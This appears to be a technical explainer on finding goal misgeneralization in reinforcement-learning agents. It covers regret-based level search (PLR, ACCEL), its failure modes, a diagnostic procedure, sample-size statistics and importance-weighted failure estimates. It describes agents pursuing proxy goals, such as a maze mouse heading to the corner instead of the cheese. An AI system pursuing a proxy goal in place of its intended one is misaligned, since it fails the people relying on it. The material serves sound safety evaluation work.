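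Subtracting the agent's score from the best achievable reward keeps the search away from unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried having the search look for low scores instead. Under most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents then did not learn to perform well on any levels.

In their training method, an adversary searches for high-regret levels and the agent trains on them. If the agent sees the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. An agent that keeps its regret below $\varepsilon$ on its worst level therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, whatever the proxy. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that deployment draws from the same space of levels. It is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level.

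The experiments tested two adversaries, PLR and ACCEL. PLR, the simpler one, draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on stored levels, and PLR updates their regret estimates during training. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the copies with high regret.

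Each adversary used one of two regret estimates. The practical one uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level as the maximum possible reward. The other calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in these small grids but not in most environments.

### Results for different shares of distinguishing levels

The experiments used three grid environments of 13×13 squares:

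- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the maze in distinguishing ones.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The mouse must reach the cheese, which lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and usually apart from it in distinguishing ones. To encourage the mouse to pursue the dish, the researchers marked the dish's position in six layers of the input and the cheese's in only one.
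- **Keys and Chests.** Most non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and most distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

Agents trained the ordinary way, on random levels from the mixture, misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys environments and about 1% in the dish environment. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. In the corner environment, every regret-based method was robust at 1%, and some at lower shares.

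ACCEL with the exact regret did best, and was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels in all three environments. With the paper's settings, a run of 200 million training steps draws about 1.6 million random levels, of which only about 16 are distinguishing at the lowest share. Ordinary training uses each of those levels once, while ACCEL can keep and copy them.

In the dish environment, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Regret-based training took roughly twice as long per step, so runs in the two cheese environments took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

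### Where the search failed

When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the standard search couldn't find any because neither adversary could create one. The ACCEL edits moved walls and starting positions but never separated the cheese from the corner. When the edits could also move the cheese, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels in the mixture. The result therefore depended heavily on the choice of edits, and the researchers knew which edit to add because they knew the proxy.

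In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. On levels with few chests, an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, so the estimate of the best achievable reward was too low and the levels appeared to have little regret.

This flaw is more serious when the agent consistently ignores its target. If a mouse stumbles on the cheese in 3% of episodes, there is a 54% chance that its highest reward after 20 episodes on a level is still zero, which makes its estimated regret zero as well. A tester therefore needs to calculate the best achievable reward independently, for example with a shortest-path program or a separate agent trained to solve the level.

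The researchers also tested one trained mouse from each setting with the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze. Some mice went to the cheese in most positions but ignored it in a few.

Estimating regret is still an open problem in 2026. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. They propose a new estimate that outperforms the existing ones in their experiments.

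*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered, instead of using regret. This makes sense for training, but it would be a bad way to find a proxy goal because it would skip the levels where a misgeneralizing agent always fails.

### Using the search to choose levels for a graph

Abdel Sadek and colleagues demonstrated that regret-based search can prevent misgeneralization during training. They didn't use it to diagnose a finished agent, and its use for choosing levels for graph analysis is untested. A reasonable procedure would be:

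1. Freeze the agent's weights.
2. Generate a large number of levels, and edit them so that the target moves relative to everything that accompanied it in training.
3. Run the agent on each level and subtract its average reward from an independent calculation of the best achievable.
4. Rerun the levels with the largest gaps, build a transition graph for each, and list the coordinates of every attractor before labeling any of them.
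5. Look for a feature that the attractors share, then test that suspected proxy on new levels made for the purpose.

Rerunning matters because the search also picks out levels where the agent failed often by chance. If the agent fails 5% of the time on each of 10,000 levels and the tester runs each level 20 times, the agent will fail five or more times on about 26 levels by chance alone.

Searching for high-regret levels also finds levels that are too hard for the agent. This does no harm in training, where the agent can learn from either kind of failure, but a tester has to distinguish lack of skill from goal misgeneralization by checking the graphs for efficient paths and a consistent destination.

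The procedure would miss any fault that barely reduces reward, such as taking the surplus key first in the corridor. It would also discard the maze with the walled-off cheese, because regret there is zero for every policy. The tester should therefore add some levels where the target is absent or out of reach. Regret also can't be calculated if nobody has decided whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better target.

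The computation needed to screen levels depends mainly on the number of states. Each exact graph of a Procgen maze takes at most 337 runs of the network, so a tester could screen 10,000 mazes with at most 3.4 million runs. In CoinRun, 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on each of 10,000 levels could take 200 million steps, as many as Langosco and colleagues used to train their agent.

### How many random levels are enough

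Without a search, the tester has to rely on chance to meet a distinguishing level. If a share $p$ of levels is distinguishing, the chance that $n$ independent random levels include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of distinguishing levels | Levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 300 levels include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
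| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 99.7% |

An agent may succeed on a distinguishing level even if it learned the wrong goal. One CoinRun agent collected a misplaced coin 59% of the time, so it failed on only 41% of such levels. If 1 in 1,000 levels is distinguishing, a tester who runs each level once needs about 7,300 levels for a 95% chance of seeing such an agent fail.

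Suppose a tester runs the agent 300 times and sees no bad outcome. If the true rate of bad outcomes were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. So the tester can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ runs with no bad outcome, the upper limit at that confidence is roughly $3/n$. Even after 300 clean runs, the agent could still fail in nearly 10,000 of a million episodes.

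The runs must also be independent draws from the conditions the agent will face. Thirty runs on each of ten mazes give 300 runs but sample only ten mazes. Even if the agent completes them all without a failure, it could still fail in up to 26% of mazes. If the 300 levels come from the training generator, the 1% limit applies only to levels from that generator. An agent with a proxy goal could pass the test and still fail on most deployment levels.

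### Finding rare failures with weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied how to find rare failures with fewer runs. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. A typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 randomly chosen starts, so a tester who ran 300,000 episodes, as many as were used in training, would expect to see only about three falls.

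They solved this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They trained a network on those failures to predict which starts were dangerous, drew a batch of random starts, and ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. This cut the typical number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. For a simulated car, it cut the number needed to find a crash from 1,000 to 5.

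The method depends on earlier agents failing in ways similar to the final agent. That is plausible when the failure is falling over, but less so when it is pursuing a proxy goal. An early maze agent gets lost in long or winding mazes, so a predictor trained on its failures would probably lead the tester to difficult mazes rather than to mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. And if the cheese was always in the corner during the agent's training, the predictor's data contains no examples of the failure the tester wants to find.

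### From searched levels to a deployment rate

Suppose a search keeps 50 levels, and the corner is an attractor in 45 of them. The agent could go to the corner in far fewer than 90% of deployment levels, because the search picked these 50 for being bad. The true share depends on how common such levels are in deployment.

Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. If a level $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in deployment and $q(x)$ in the test, and $c(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then the estimated deployment failure rate is

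$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i)$$

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in half of the test mazes but only 1% of deployment mazes. The agent fails in 80% of those mazes and 2% of the rest, so its unweighted failure rate on the test is 41%. The weights are $0.01/0.5=0.02$ for mazes with the cheese away from the corner and $0.99/0.5=1.98$ for the rest, which gives a deployment failure rate of 2.8%.

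The correction requires both probabilities and a test that has some chance of sampling every level where the agent could fail. Uesato and colleagues knew the distribution of starting conditions and designed their sampling so that they could calculate the weights. A store of levels that ACCEL has edited many times has no simple $q(x)$, and a developer who doesn't know what deployment will look like can't specify $p(x)$.

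In that case, the tester should report the result separately for each type of level. A result such as "the mouse goes to the corner in 80% of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere" remains useful if the mix of levels in deployment changes, provided the mazes are otherwise similar and the tester measured the rate on new mazes of that type instead of the ones the search selected.
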